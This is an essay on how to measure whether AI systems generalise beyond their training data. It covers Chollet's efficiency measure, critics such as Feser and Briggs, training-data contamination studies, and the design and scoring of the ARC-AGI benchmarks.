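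These figures are invented, and nobody could calculate real ones, for the same reason nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's score. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, adds that Chollet's use of ratios makes the choice of programming language matter even more. If GD is 1/100 in one language and every program needs a million extra bits in another, GD becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1, so the same task moves from one end of the scale to the other. The definition allows such a wasteful language, though few people would choose one.

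Gurevich thinks the mathematics is more useful as inspiration than as a foundation, and Chollet's practical advice doesn't depend on it. Chollet advises testers to compare systems with similar prior knowledge, set them the same new tasks and pass mark, and see which needs less experience to reach it. He based his own benchmark on this method, using small puzzles that give the test-taker only a few examples.

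### McCarthy's brittle experts

Chollet credits Alan Turing with first setting out, in 1950, the idea that machines could learn new skills much as children do, and names John McCarthy among the pioneers who long championed it. He also quotes Hernández-Orallo's definition of AI as the attempt to build machines that "do tasks they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". Chollet describes this as a paraphrase of McCarthy, but Hernández-Orallo offered it as a step beyond McCarthy's definition, which referred only to making "intelligent machines".

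In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1983) called the expert systems of the day "brittle" because they were hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind and usually could not detect when a problem was beyond their limits. His main example was Mycin, a program that advised doctors on blood infections and meningitis. Mycin outscored practising physicians and matched specialists in its own domain. But when it was told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would probably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then.

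McCarthy and Chollet would treat this failure differently. McCarthy wanted to give machines common sense, including much everyday knowledge in a form they could use for many purposes. Chollet's measure counts knowledge that developers put in by hand as priors, and lowers the score for any task that knowledge helps with. Both could be right, since a machine with more common sense would be more useful in a hospital even if its developers deserved the credit. McCarthy also accepted that many useful programs need no common sense. Mycin, for example, worked reasonably well as long as the doctor using it had common sense.

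### Speed of adaptation

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI as a goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that learns quickly and whose tasks could include some beyond human ability. They say their idea is closest to Chollet's, but they object to his use of "general" and to his view that researchers should measure progress against people. Human-level ability seems to them an arbitrary target because systems that improve by playing against themselves can surpass humans without imitating them.

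Human ability can be a useful reference in a test even if it is a poor goal. If people can learn a task in ten minutes, testers know that a machine didn't fail because the task was impossible, and they know roughly how much practice is reasonable. For tasks beyond human ability, testers can only compare machines with each other.

Speed is different from efficiency. A system that plays ten million simulated games overnight learns quickly but, by Chollet's measure, very inefficiently. Which matters depends on the work. Overnight practice is fine for a board game, but a surgical robot can't practise on ten million patients. Chollet recognises that a measure of efficiency could include time, computing power, energy and risk, but he uses information because he thinks it is most helpful to research. Goldfeder and colleagues mention both speed and efficiency under realistic limits on resources,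 but don't specify a unit of measurement.

They expect the best results from specialists, and write that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. Their example of what concentrating on one problem can achieve is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But a system that can learn to become a protein specialist one month and a laundry specialist the next must be broader than either, so their proposal still requires a good deal of generality, even though it drops the word "general".

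### Working out what the task is

A written question reveals much of what someone in the real situation would have to notice. If an exam describes a flooded cellar and mentions the burst pipe, the rising water and the fuse box, the candidate knows that the fuse box matters. Someone standing in the cellar has to notice it, realise that the electricity is more urgent than the leak, and decide to deal with it first. A system that answers the exam question perfectly might still fail to notice the fuse box in a real cellar.

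The medical program Mycin didn't have to look for facts itself, because it asked questions that its makers had chosen and the user replied with single words or standard phrases. It also couldn't predict the effects of a treatment, such as giving the patient penicillin. McCarthy thought that any program that plans intelligently must be able to work out the effects of its own actions. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, he complained that researchers were redefining AI so that people would do parts of the job that a human-level program would have to do for itself. They were settling for a "bounded informatic situation", roughly one in which somebody has already decided which facts could matter.

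An agent also affects what it learns. In Chollet's formula, training experience depends on both the task and the system's actions, so a learner that tries informative things gets better experience. Feedback may be partial, late or absent. Chollet assumes that the learner is trying to score well and does not model why. In the cellar, nobody says what counts as a good score, and a test that leaves the goal unstated measures something his formula assumes.

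The investment firm Sequoia defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out", which Briggs quotes in *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*. Sequoia means forming hypotheses, testing them, reaching dead ends and changing course. That definition covers finding a way to a goal, but in Sequoia's account the user has usually chosen the goal already.

Mistakes also have worse consequences when a system has to act. A candidate who gets a written question wrong loses a mark and can go on to the next one, but an agent that experiments with the wiring in a cellar may do damage that prevents a second attempt.

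### What a buyer or a regulator needs to know

A port considering whether to let an AI system schedule its ships learns very little from hearing that the system is an AGI. It wants to know what the system will do when a lock gate jams during a storm and two captains report emergencies at once. The system might handle the situation, stop and call a person, or continue confidently and get things wrong, as Mycin did with cholera. Since its record on ordinary days doesn't show which it will do, its record on unfamiliar problems is better evidence, particularly if the testers note how often it failed without detecting the failure.

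The same evidence matters for oversight. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, argues that people who supervise AI need to know its abilities as well as its success at particular tasks, because abilities affect how it is likely to behave outside controlled conditions or when something goes wrong.

Developers check a system for the dangerous abilities they expect it to have. If it can pick up skills they never trained, those checks are incomplete, and the better it does on unfamiliar tasks, the more dangerous abilities they may have missed. Its results on those tasks don't show which abilities they missed or whether the system would misuse them.

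### Does a test need a definition first?

The philosopher Edward Feser would object to this approach. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), he argues that nobody can detect intelligence without first saying what it is. He was criticizing Chen and colleagues' comment in *Nature*, whose starting definition is a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. If "cognitive" means "requiring intelligence", he says, the definition is circular. He also thinks it is too broad, like defining gold as a yellow metal, which would let a miner "prove" that a lump of pyrite was gold.

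Feser takes intelligence to be the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another. In his view, skill at mathematics or language is a result of intelligence, not intelligence itself.

Chollet anticipated this kind of objection. He writes that many definitions may be valid and that his only has to be "actionable", meaning that researchers can use it to build tests and measure progress. Hernández-Orallo goes further and says that his book on evaluating intelligence doesn't define the word (Hernández-Orallo and Steffen, 2025). He prefers to study particular capabilities without assuming that the system is intelligent.

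People used thermometers for more than a century before physicists could explain what temperature was. They trusted thermometers because the instruments agreed with one another and their readings predicted events such as water freezing. People could come to trust a test of unfamiliar tasks in a similar way, and Chollet says that an ideal benchmark should show how well success on it predicts success at real tasks. Until someone has shown that for such a test, the objection has force. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant makes a related point in a reply that Gurevich prints, asking what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to.

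The modest defence works only for modest claims. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, a page from the organisation that runs the tests based on Chollet's puzzles, defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. It also describes the organisation's benchmark as the only one that measures progress towards general intelligence. This is a claim about what general intelligence is, and it needs more support than the definition being "actionable". Feser's demand for a definition is fair here. The demand has much less force against someone who reports only that a system learned 60 of 100 new tasks as quickly as an average adult, although that person must still say what "new" means.

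### Would trained skill be enough?

A business that wants its invoices processed has no reason to care whether the software learned efficiently. Chollet accepts this and says skill at a task is a good measure when that task is all anyone wants done. ARC Prize calls the automation of most valuable work a useful goal but the wrong measure of intelligence. If developers can train a system for every job that matters, its ability at unfamiliar tasks might have little effect on the economy.

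The cost of preparation limits how many tasks developers can train a system for. Suppose it costs $100,000 to collect the data and train a system for one new kind of task. Split among 50,000 firms, that is $2 each, but if only one firm needs the task done, and only once, that firm would have to cover the full $100,000 and will ask a person instead. Much work is like this, such as merging two companies' odd filing systems or finding out why a particular machine keeps stopping. Cheaper preparation would leave less of this work to people, and so would training on varied tasks if the skill carried over. Skill that carries over to tasks nobody trained for is out-of-domain ability, so a developer who relied on it would want to measure it.

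The objection is also right that customers don't mind who does the learning. Chollet notes that his two ways of judging generalisation, with and without the developer's knowledge, become the same if the developer counts as part of the system. By that standard, an AI company whose engineers can prepare a model for any new job within a week is very adaptable, even if the model alone is not. For a customer who can wait a week, this may be as good as a model that adapts by itself. It doesn't help during the storm at the port, when the system has to manage without its engineers.

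### Can behaviour show understanding?

Feser's deeper objection would apply to any test. Using John Searle's terms, he says that AI programs respond only to the "syntax" of words (their physical form), not to their "semantics" (what they stand for). Because form and meaning usually go together, a program can still produce what an intelligent person would write. He compares this to stage magic. The audience knows that the magician's methods could not produce real magic, however good the trick, and he thinks the methods of AI cannot produce real intelligence either.

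He adds that programs are often "tripped up" when form doesn't match meaning, and that this reveals their lack of understanding. Unfamiliar tasks should include many such cases. But if further training stops the mistakes, Feser counts the result as a more convincing imitation, so a test could illustrate his view but not count against it. This is consistent, since he regards the question as one about concepts rather than evidence, but it means that no test can settle it. Some of his readers asked whether a lack of intelligence would permanently prevent computers from doing anything, and pointed out that a machine that made great discoveries would change the world whether or not it was intelligent.

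Briggs offers a simpler argument, that handling something new doesn't take intelligence. A straight line drawn through some data points predicts values nobody has measured, but the line is plainly not intelligent. Chollet would agree, because a new point on the same line is only slightly new, and a system that only fits the simplest curve to its data can succeed only where generalisation difficulty is zero. The example is a good reason for making test tasks differ more from the training data. Briggs also says that a program would still be following a script even if it built models its programmers had never thought of. That claim, like Feser's, doesn't depend on what the program does.

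People already disagree in the same way about Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) distinguishes people who think language models have passed and are therefore showing signs of intelligence, those who think the models have passed without being intelligent, and those who deny that they have passed. A test of unfamiliar tasks would probably divide people similarly.

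Goldfeder and colleagues leave Searle's objection to philosophers because it gives engineers nothing to test. This seems right for a port or a regulator, since the ships' safety depends on what the system does. But it wouldn't help someone who wanted to know whether the system means what it says, or whether anyone should care about its welfare. Success at unfamiliar tasks is evidence of competence, but Searle's followers and their opponents disagree about whether competence can exist without understanding.

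## What counts as outside the training domain of a model trained on much of the internet?

The edge of a training domain is easy to find when the domain is small. Deep Blue's makers programmed it for chess, so draughts was outside its domain. A large language model learns from far more text than anyone could read, and the leading companies don't publish that text. If such a model does something surprising, it may have worked out how to do it, or its training text may have included something very similar, such as an old forum post. People can therefore agree about what the model did but disagree about whether the task was new to it.

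### New to whom?

Chollet sorts generalisation into degrees, according to how much a situation differs from those already met.

| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases that it or its makers have fully covered | A noughts-and-crosses program that works through every possible game |
| Local | New cases of a known task, after many examples | A program that tells cats from dogs in photos it has not seen |
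| Broad | Many related tasks, including situations its makers could not foresee | A robot that makes coffee in a stranger's kitchen |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | People, who learned to drive cars although their ancestors evolved without them |

The degree of generalisation required depends on the system's training as well as on the task. To work in a new kitchen, a robot trained in a single kitchen needs broad generalisation, while a robot that has practised in a million kitchens, with every layout and make of coffee machine, needs only local generalisation. A model trained on much of the internet likewise needs only local generalisation for a great many tasks, and nobody has a list of them.

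Chollet also separates tasks that are new only to the system from tasks that are new to its developers as well. Suppose a programmer writes tax software and includes a rule for farmers. The first farmer's tax return is new to the software, but the programmer had planned for it. Chollet calls success here system-centric generalisation. If the government then introduces a tax on drones and the software handles it without help, the success is developer-aware generalisation, because the tax was new to the programmer too.

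Language models are often trained on tasks their developers have never heard of. For example, the training data may contain thousands of conversions between two obscure knitting notations, and the developers could still honestly say that they didn't prepare the model for that task. Chollet's stricter standard still works, since it requires the task to be new to both the model and its developers, but testers have to search the training data as well as ask the developers.

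### Four kinds of novelty

A task can also be new in different ways. It may be a new instance of a known task, a new combination of known skills, a new kind of task, or a request for a new result in a familiar subject.

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote mathematics problems that test some of these separately. To test new instances, models practised counting the rectangles that the sides and diagonals of an octagon can form, then had to do the same for a twelve-sided figure. To test combinations, models practised finding the highest common factor of two whole numbers and, separately, the roots of polynomials, then had to find the highest common factor of two polynomials.

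They also wrote problems that call for a change of strategy. In one practice problem, the model counts the five-letter words it can make from three Cs, two As and two Ts, which it can do case by case. The test problem asks for the number of words of length n when there are n − 1 copies of each of three letters. The number of cases grows quickly with n, so it is easier to start with the 3<sup>n</sup> words that unlimited letters would allow and subtract the three that repeat a single letter n times. The answer is 3<sup>n</sup> − 3, or 59,046 for ten-letter words.

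Sun and colleagues trained Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, on practice problems. The models improved notably on larger problems of the same kind, much less on combinations, and hardly at all on changes of strategy. But they had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, which may have included the shortcut, so it was new only relative to the practice problems. The experiment measures what the practice added, and the models may have had other abilities that it left unchanged.

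All these problems are mathematics questions with a single correct answer, so none is a new kind of task for a language model. A better example of one would be a game without instructions, in which the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules. When an AI system proves an open conjecture, as several did in 2026, the result is new, but proving theorems is a familiar kind of task.

A task's novelty is therefore separate from its difficulty. Most ten-year-olds can learn an unpublished card game, while almost nobody can prove a famous conjecture, but learning the game may be better evidence of ability outside the training domain. One person can cite a proof to show that AI is general, another can cite a failed children's puzzle to show that it isn't, and both may have their facts right.

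### Tests that leak into the training data

Contamination is the presence of test tasks, or close copies, in a model's training data. Developers usually look for it by searching the data for runs of text that also appear in the test. For GPT-4, OpenAI searched for matching strings of 50 characters. This kind of search misses test tasks that appear in the training data in different words.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much these searches miss. They studied Olmo 3, a model whose makers publish its training data. They searched all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the much larger body of text used at the start, 260 gigabytes in total. Software turned each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings had similar lists. A language model then judged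 whether the passages closest to each test question posed the same task or a broader task that included it.

The training data contained at least one such double for every question in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the competition problems from CodeForces. One exercise was to flatten a list that contains other lists, and the data included a program that did this by a different method. The best standard filter removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces doubles, and all the filters together removed less than 11%. Spiesberger and colleagues also found word-for-word copies of about half the test questions in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed this error.

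Flattening a list is a standard exercise for most programming students, so a large enough collection of code will contain it many times. The doubles therefore don't mean that anyone cheated. But a model's success at standard exercises is weak evidence of how it would do on an unusual one.

In a second experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark that tests reasoning about short stories such as murder mysteries. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by about as much on the half the models had not practised. Training on texts that resembled the questions but were not doubles made almost no difference. Accuracy on the unpractised half still rose by 10 or 11 points when the reworded questions made up only four in every 10,000 training items, roughly the share of doubles the researchers estimate in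 real training data.

Spiesberger and colleagues call the gain "shallow generalization" because scores on a different benchmark of detective stories did not improve. This part of the evidence is weaker because Olmo 3 scored 28% on the detective stories, where guessing would get about 24%, so the stories may have been too hard for it to show any improvement.

Many benchmarks rely on a private test set, a group of tasks that the makers withhold from developers so that nobody can train a model on them. But a model can still prepare for the private questions if they closely resemble the public ones. Spiesberger and colleagues found that models improved even on the half of MuSR they hadn't practised on, so keeping those questions private wouldn't have prevented the gain.

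### Practising on lookalikes

A developer can also deliberately prepare a model for a private test. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces the third version of ARC Prize's test, describes how. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the official test puzzles are private. A developer can have a model write more puzzles in the style of the public ones, solve them and check the solutions automatically. The developer then trains the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating the process with the improved model can produce millions of puzzles.

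Suppose puzzle writers draw on 50 basic operations, such as reflecting a shape or filling a gap, and each puzzle uses three of them in a row. There are 50<sup>3</sup> = 125,000 possible sequences, so a developer who generates a million random puzzles for training will cover each sequence about eight times on average. The model will then almost certainly have practised every sequence in a private test of 120 puzzles. The test will measure local rather than broad generalisation, even though the developer never saw it.

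The test's makers can respond by using a 51st operation that appears in none of the public puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* recommends private tasks that differ in kind from the public ones, and uses such tasks itself.

ARC Prize believes that training on similar tasks, deliberate or not, helped leading models with the first two versions of its ARC test. Its published evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, first reported in *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). The model received the grids as rows of numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours. In its reasoning, it nevertheless called 3 green and 6 magenta, matching ARC's colour code. Someone who knew the ten colours but not their numbers would guess both correctly one time in 90.

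This is good evidence that Gemini 3's training data included ARC material and that the model could recognise it from the format alone. It is much weaker evidence that the model was trained on generated puzzles, because the public puzzles have been online since 2019 and a model could learn the colour code from programs and articles about them. The colour code also does not suggest that the training data included any private puzzles. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the exposure was accidental or how much it raised the score. Comparing Gemini's results on ordinary ARC puzzles with its results on equally hard ones with unfamiliar kinds of rule would be more informative.

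### Moving the test away from known data

Researchers who train a model themselves know exactly what it was trained on. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch to apply two operations to strings of letters. The "shift" replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The "move" takes the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem used two operations in a row, and the model had to write out both the intermediate string and the final one. The researchers then changed the test in steps.

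| What was new in the test | Practised | Tested | Fully correct | Average distance from the correct text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new operations | Shift, shift | Shift, shift | 100% | 0 |
| The combination | Every pairing except move, move | Move, move | 0.01% | 0.13 |
| One operation | Shift, shift | Shift, move | 0% | 0.17 |
| Both operations | Shift, shift | Move, move | 0% | 0.30 |

The two scores of 0% prove little, because a model that had only practised shifts had no way to learn what a move was. The failure on a new combination is more informative, because these models had practised moves, but never two in a row. They always got the intermediate string right but almost always got the final one wrong. Zhao and colleagues think the models were following the most similar sequence they had practised.

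In another test, models trained to do a shift followed by a move had to do the move first. They got every final answer right but every intermediate step wrong. Both orders give the same result (APPLE becomes CCYRN either way), so the routine from training still produced the correct answer. Scoring only the final answers would have given the models a perfect score on a new combination.

Models quickly learned the unfamiliar sequences they had failed on when these made up about 1.5 in every 10,000 examples of further training. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to adapt a model with little data, but it also means that a test task stays outside the training domain only if almost nothing like it gets into the data.

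Zhao and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, a model's average error on a test is no more than

training error + 2B × Δ + a term that shrinks as the training set grows

where B is the largest possible error on one question. Δ measures how much the mix of problems in the test differs from the mix in training, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. The formula sets an upper limit on the error, so it can guarantee success near the training data but cannot predict failure far from it. If half the test questions are of a kind that never occurs in training, Δ is at least 0.5 and the limit is at least B. Every model meets that limit, however well or badly it does. The case for failure far from the training data therefore rests on the experiments.

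In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tested a model much further outside its training domain. It was trained on English text from before 1931, when there were no programmable electronic computers, and they asked it to write Python programs. They showed it some examples and gave it 100 attempts at each problem. It solved a few, but all its correct programs were either one line long or small changes to the examples. For instance, given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Models of the same design trained on the modern web, which includes code, did far better.

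The model has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War, so some later text got past the filters. Some programming material may have got past them too, and in Zhao's experiments even a small amount of practice made a large difference. But the model's programming ability is so limited that its training data can't have included much of this material.

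### Do the results apply to leading models?

Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. They found similar trends when they tested existing models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters on the same problems, after some training on the letter strings. Leading models are far larger and have been trained on a huge variety of tasks, which may have taught them to combine operations in general. Their training data also includes text about ciphers and rotating letters, so the same puzzles wouldn't be new to them. Researchers can control everything a model learns only if the model is small, so the models they can control are poor substitutes for leading ones.

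*ARC-AGI-3* is sceptical about current AI, but it accepts that models trained to reason at length before answering can handle tasks further from their training data than earlier models could, provided they have extensive knowledge of the subject. The near-zero scores in Zhao's experiments are therefore a poor guide to how leading models would do on new combinations. The finding that slight exposure can have a large effect is more likely to hold for leading models, because Spiesberger and colleagues found something similar in ready-made models from two developers, though these were also fairly small.

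Hawkins (2025), in *Improving AGI Evaluation*, suggests testing a larger model by training it only on material from before a certain date, then asking it for something that people produced later. His example is the paper that introduced Bitcoin, which combined earlier ideas and required no laboratory work. A developer could also leave out one subject in one language, such as chemistry in Portuguese, and ask the model to write a chemistry textbook in Portuguese. The Bitcoin test requires a new result in a familiar subject, while the textbook test requires a new combination of known skills. Neither involves a new kind of task, and both require the developer to deliberately withhold useful material from an expensive model.

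### Was a text predictor already general in 2023?

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, argue that language models had already gone beyond their training by 2023. Earlier AI systems, even those that did many tasks, did only the ones their engineers had in mind. Language models learned to predict text and could then translate, summarise, explain and make decisions. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare these models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but could run many kinds of program.

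They emphasize most a model's ability to learn a task from the user's instructions. For example, a user can define "equiantonyms" as opposites with the same number of letters, such as "open" and "shut", and ask for some. In their view, this ability extends a model's range from the tasks in its training data to any task that someone can describe.

Agüera y Arcas told Musser that predicting text is special because it requires considerable knowledge of the world. A model continuing the sentence "Take the cake out of the oven when" needs to know something about cakes. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains much broader abilities. In people, however, brain damage can destroy language and leave the ability to play chess or do mathematics intact.

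The essay also warns that exam results can mislead, because developers may have trained a model narrowly on the types of question in the exam. This is much the same as the worry about contamination. Marcus (2023) rejected the essay's main claim in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, about a week after the essay appeared.

Much of this dispute is about what "trained" means. Developers train a model *for* a task when they choose examples of it and reward success. They train a model *on* a task whenever the data contains examples, whether or not anyone put them there for that purpose. A model could learn to summarise articles without being trained for it, because the web is full of articles with summaries attached, and the model would have trained on a vast number of them. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would count this as ability beyond training. Someone who judges by what the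 data contains would not, even if they agreed with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig about the quality of every summary.

*ARC-AGI-3* uses both meanings. It describes general intelligence as the ability to deal with problems that a system "was not specifically designed or trained for", and summarising would qualify. But it also criticises models for needing enough knowledge of a subject in their training data, which is a reason not to count summarising.

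Some of the essay's examples are valid under either meaning. It says that models can translate between two languages even when the training data has no example translations between them. This is a new combination of known skills, since the training data includes both languages. Equiantonyms are probably another, because opposites and word lengths are both familiar. However, they may not be new to later models, because the essay, which defines them, has been online since 2023.

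The argument has also become harder to apply. In 2023 it was mainly about what models gained from predicting text. Developers now also train models directly on tasks that a computer can grade, such as programming. Models have become much better at these tasks, but their success is no longer evidence of abilities they weren't trained for.

Even if everyone agreed on what "trained" meant, researchers would still have to measure how quickly performance falls as tasks move away from the training data, and whether it falls less in larger models. Results from the model trained on old books give each side some support. It learned a little Python from a few examples, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would expect, and larger versions did slightly better, but models trained on code did far better. The companies that build leading models could search their own training data for near copies of a task before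 presenting success at it as evidence of generality. Outsiders can't do that, so they have to invent tasks that the data is very unlikely to contain.

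## How does a test built from unfamiliar tasks work?

A test built from unfamiliar tasks needs a hundred or more puzzles that are unfamiliar to the model, differ from one another, and that ordinary people can solve. It also needs a scoring rule that rewards learning rather than luck. Chollet has worked on building such tests since 2019, and since 2024 through ARC Prize, which he co-founded. His three ARC-AGI tests (ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus) are the fullest example.

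### Coloured grids

In the grid puzzles of the first version, ARC-AGI-1, the test-taker has to work out the rule behind the examples and apply it to a new grid of up to 30 rows and 30 columns. The invented puzzle below is much smaller than most real ones, and each number stands for a colour.

```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
before    after      before    after      before    after
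1 1 0 0   1 1 0 0    1 1 0 0   0 0 0 0    3 0 0 1   ?
1 1 0 0   1 1 0 0    0 0 0 2   0 0 0 2    3 3 0 1
0 0 0 2   0 0 0 0    0 2 2 2   0 2 2 2    3 3 0 0
```

Zero means an empty square. Several rules fit the first example, such as "keep the blue shape" (blue is 1), "clear the bottom row", "erase any single square" and "keep the largest shape". Only the last of these also fits the second example, so the answer to the test is the green shape alone. The test-taker has to draw the whole grid and gets two attempts. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes other puzzles in which the rule is to complete a pattern or let objects fall as if by gravity.

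These puzzles require no language or factual knowledge. Chollet and colleagues assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic grasp of objects, shapes and small numbers that children usually have before age four. People wrote every puzzle by hand.

### How the first two versions wore out

The best of 913 teams in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Its program combined ready-made operations in a huge number of ways until one combination fitted the examples. Progress was slow for the next few years, even though language models were improving quickly at most other tasks. In the 2024 competition, an entry reached 53.5% through "test-time training", which adjusts a model on each puzzle's examples before it answers. Then OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 87.5% using a very large amount of computation. ARC Prize announced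 that result as a breakthrough on 20 December 2024.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids, but its rules apply in several steps or use a shape as a symbol for something else. People spend about five minutes on one of these puzzles, compared with 30 seconds for the older kind, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. In April 2025, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reported that o3 at a medium setting solved only about 3% of them.

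That version remained difficult for AI systems for little more than a year. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reported that the winning score in the annual ARC-AGI-2 competition, whose entries are usually far smaller systems, rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026. Some of this rise may have come from practice on similar puzzles, and ARC Prize designed its third test partly to make such practice less useful.

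### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small computer games, which ARC Prize calls environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in 16 colours, takes one action and sees what changes. Nothing moves while the player is thinking, so fast reactions don't help. Each game lets the player use some or all of five keys, an undo button and a click on any square.

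In ARC-AGI-3, the instructions to a model begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and otherwise explain only how to submit a move. They don't explain what the keys do or what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents this as the main difference from the earlier tests. In an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, the test-taker doesn't know the rule at first, but does know that the task is to find it and apply it to the last grid.

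In a game called cd82, one key rotates a bucket, another pours paint, and a small picture sits in the top left corner. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the player has to work out that the picture is a target to copy and that the bucket must face the right way before it is dipped. It is easy to understand what each key press does, but hard to see what the key presses are for. The game's name offers no clue, because each game's public name is a meaningless four-character code.

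Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy lesson in how the game works, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers assume the same kind of basic knowledge as before, plus simple physics such as gravity and bouncing and the idea that some objects act on purpose. They banned letters, numbers, pictures of real things such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go".

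People who have played video games still have an advantage over those who haven't, because levels and undo buttons are conventions too. Language models' training data also includes a lot of text about games, so this probably doesn't bias the comparison between people and models much.

### Keeping the games new

ARC Prize has published 25 of the games and kept 110 private. It tests commercial models on 55 of the private games, which it calls "semi-private" because the companies' computers have to receive each screen during a test. It uses the other 55 for its competition, and very few people have access to them.

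The public games are only meant to show the format, and most of the private ones deliberately work in different ways.

Public and private scores are therefore hard to compare, and ARC Prize has added to the difficulty by contradicting itself about which games are harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as significantly harder for both people and AI, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. The results of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fit the earlier description. It scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% officially, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

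The games also have to differ from one another. The designers check this by comparing program lengths, as Chollet does in his formula. They regard two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate programs, one for each game, combined.

This check is lenient. Suppose each game needs a program of 1,000 lines, and 600 of those lines could be the same for both. A joint program would need 1,400 lines, only 30% fewer than the 2,000 lines of the two separate programs, so the games would pass even though they share more than half their logic. If 1,000 lines is the shortest program for each game, the pair would fail only if solving the second game took no extra code. The check therefore catches only near-copies, and the designers have to judge smaller overlaps themselves.

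Software also plays each game by pressing buttons at random, up to a million times, to check that players are unlikely to win by luck. Random play should beat a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. The designers allow a higher rate in the opening tutorial levels, and random play wins the first level of one public game, ls20, once in 355 tries.

### Testing the games on people

ARC Prize invited members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco and paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished. About ten people tried each game, with no practice and only one attempt. A game qualified only if at least two people completed every level. Otherwise it went back to its developer. People tried 414 candidate games, roughly three times as many as ended up in the test.

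The launch announcement summed this up as "Humans score 100%", but the two-person rule guarantees much less than those words suggest. Suppose everybody has a one-in-five chance of finishing a particular game. The chance that at least two of ten people finish it is

1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup> − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8<sup>9</sup> ≈ 0.62

so a game that defeats four people in five will qualify more often than not.

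ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* shows that completion rates varied widely among the public games. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did. Across all 25 games, people finished 145 of their 342 attempts, or 42%.

That figure may understate what people can do. In the study as a whole, half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, although nobody had to stop before 30. Testers earned more by finishing many games than by struggling with one, so they had a reason to give up early on a hard game. The researchers excluded the testers who did this most blatantly.

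### Counting moves

A system's score depends on how many levels it finishes and how many actions it takes. For each finished level, the scorer divides the number of human actions by the number of system actions and squares the result. Each level is then weighted by its number, so level 3 counts three times as much as level 1.

In a game with five levels, the number ARC Prize uses in its examples, a system might finish the first four and fail the last.

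| Level | Human actions | System's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | **15** | **5.5** |

The score for the game is 5.5/15, or 36.7%. Even if the system had matched the human number on all four levels, it would have scored only 10/15, or 66.7%. The score for the whole test is the average over all the games.

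A system can score above 1 on a level by using fewer actions than people do, which can offset a low score on another level. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* caps the score for each level at 1.15, so that one lucky shortcut can't distort the total, and caps the score for each game at 100%.

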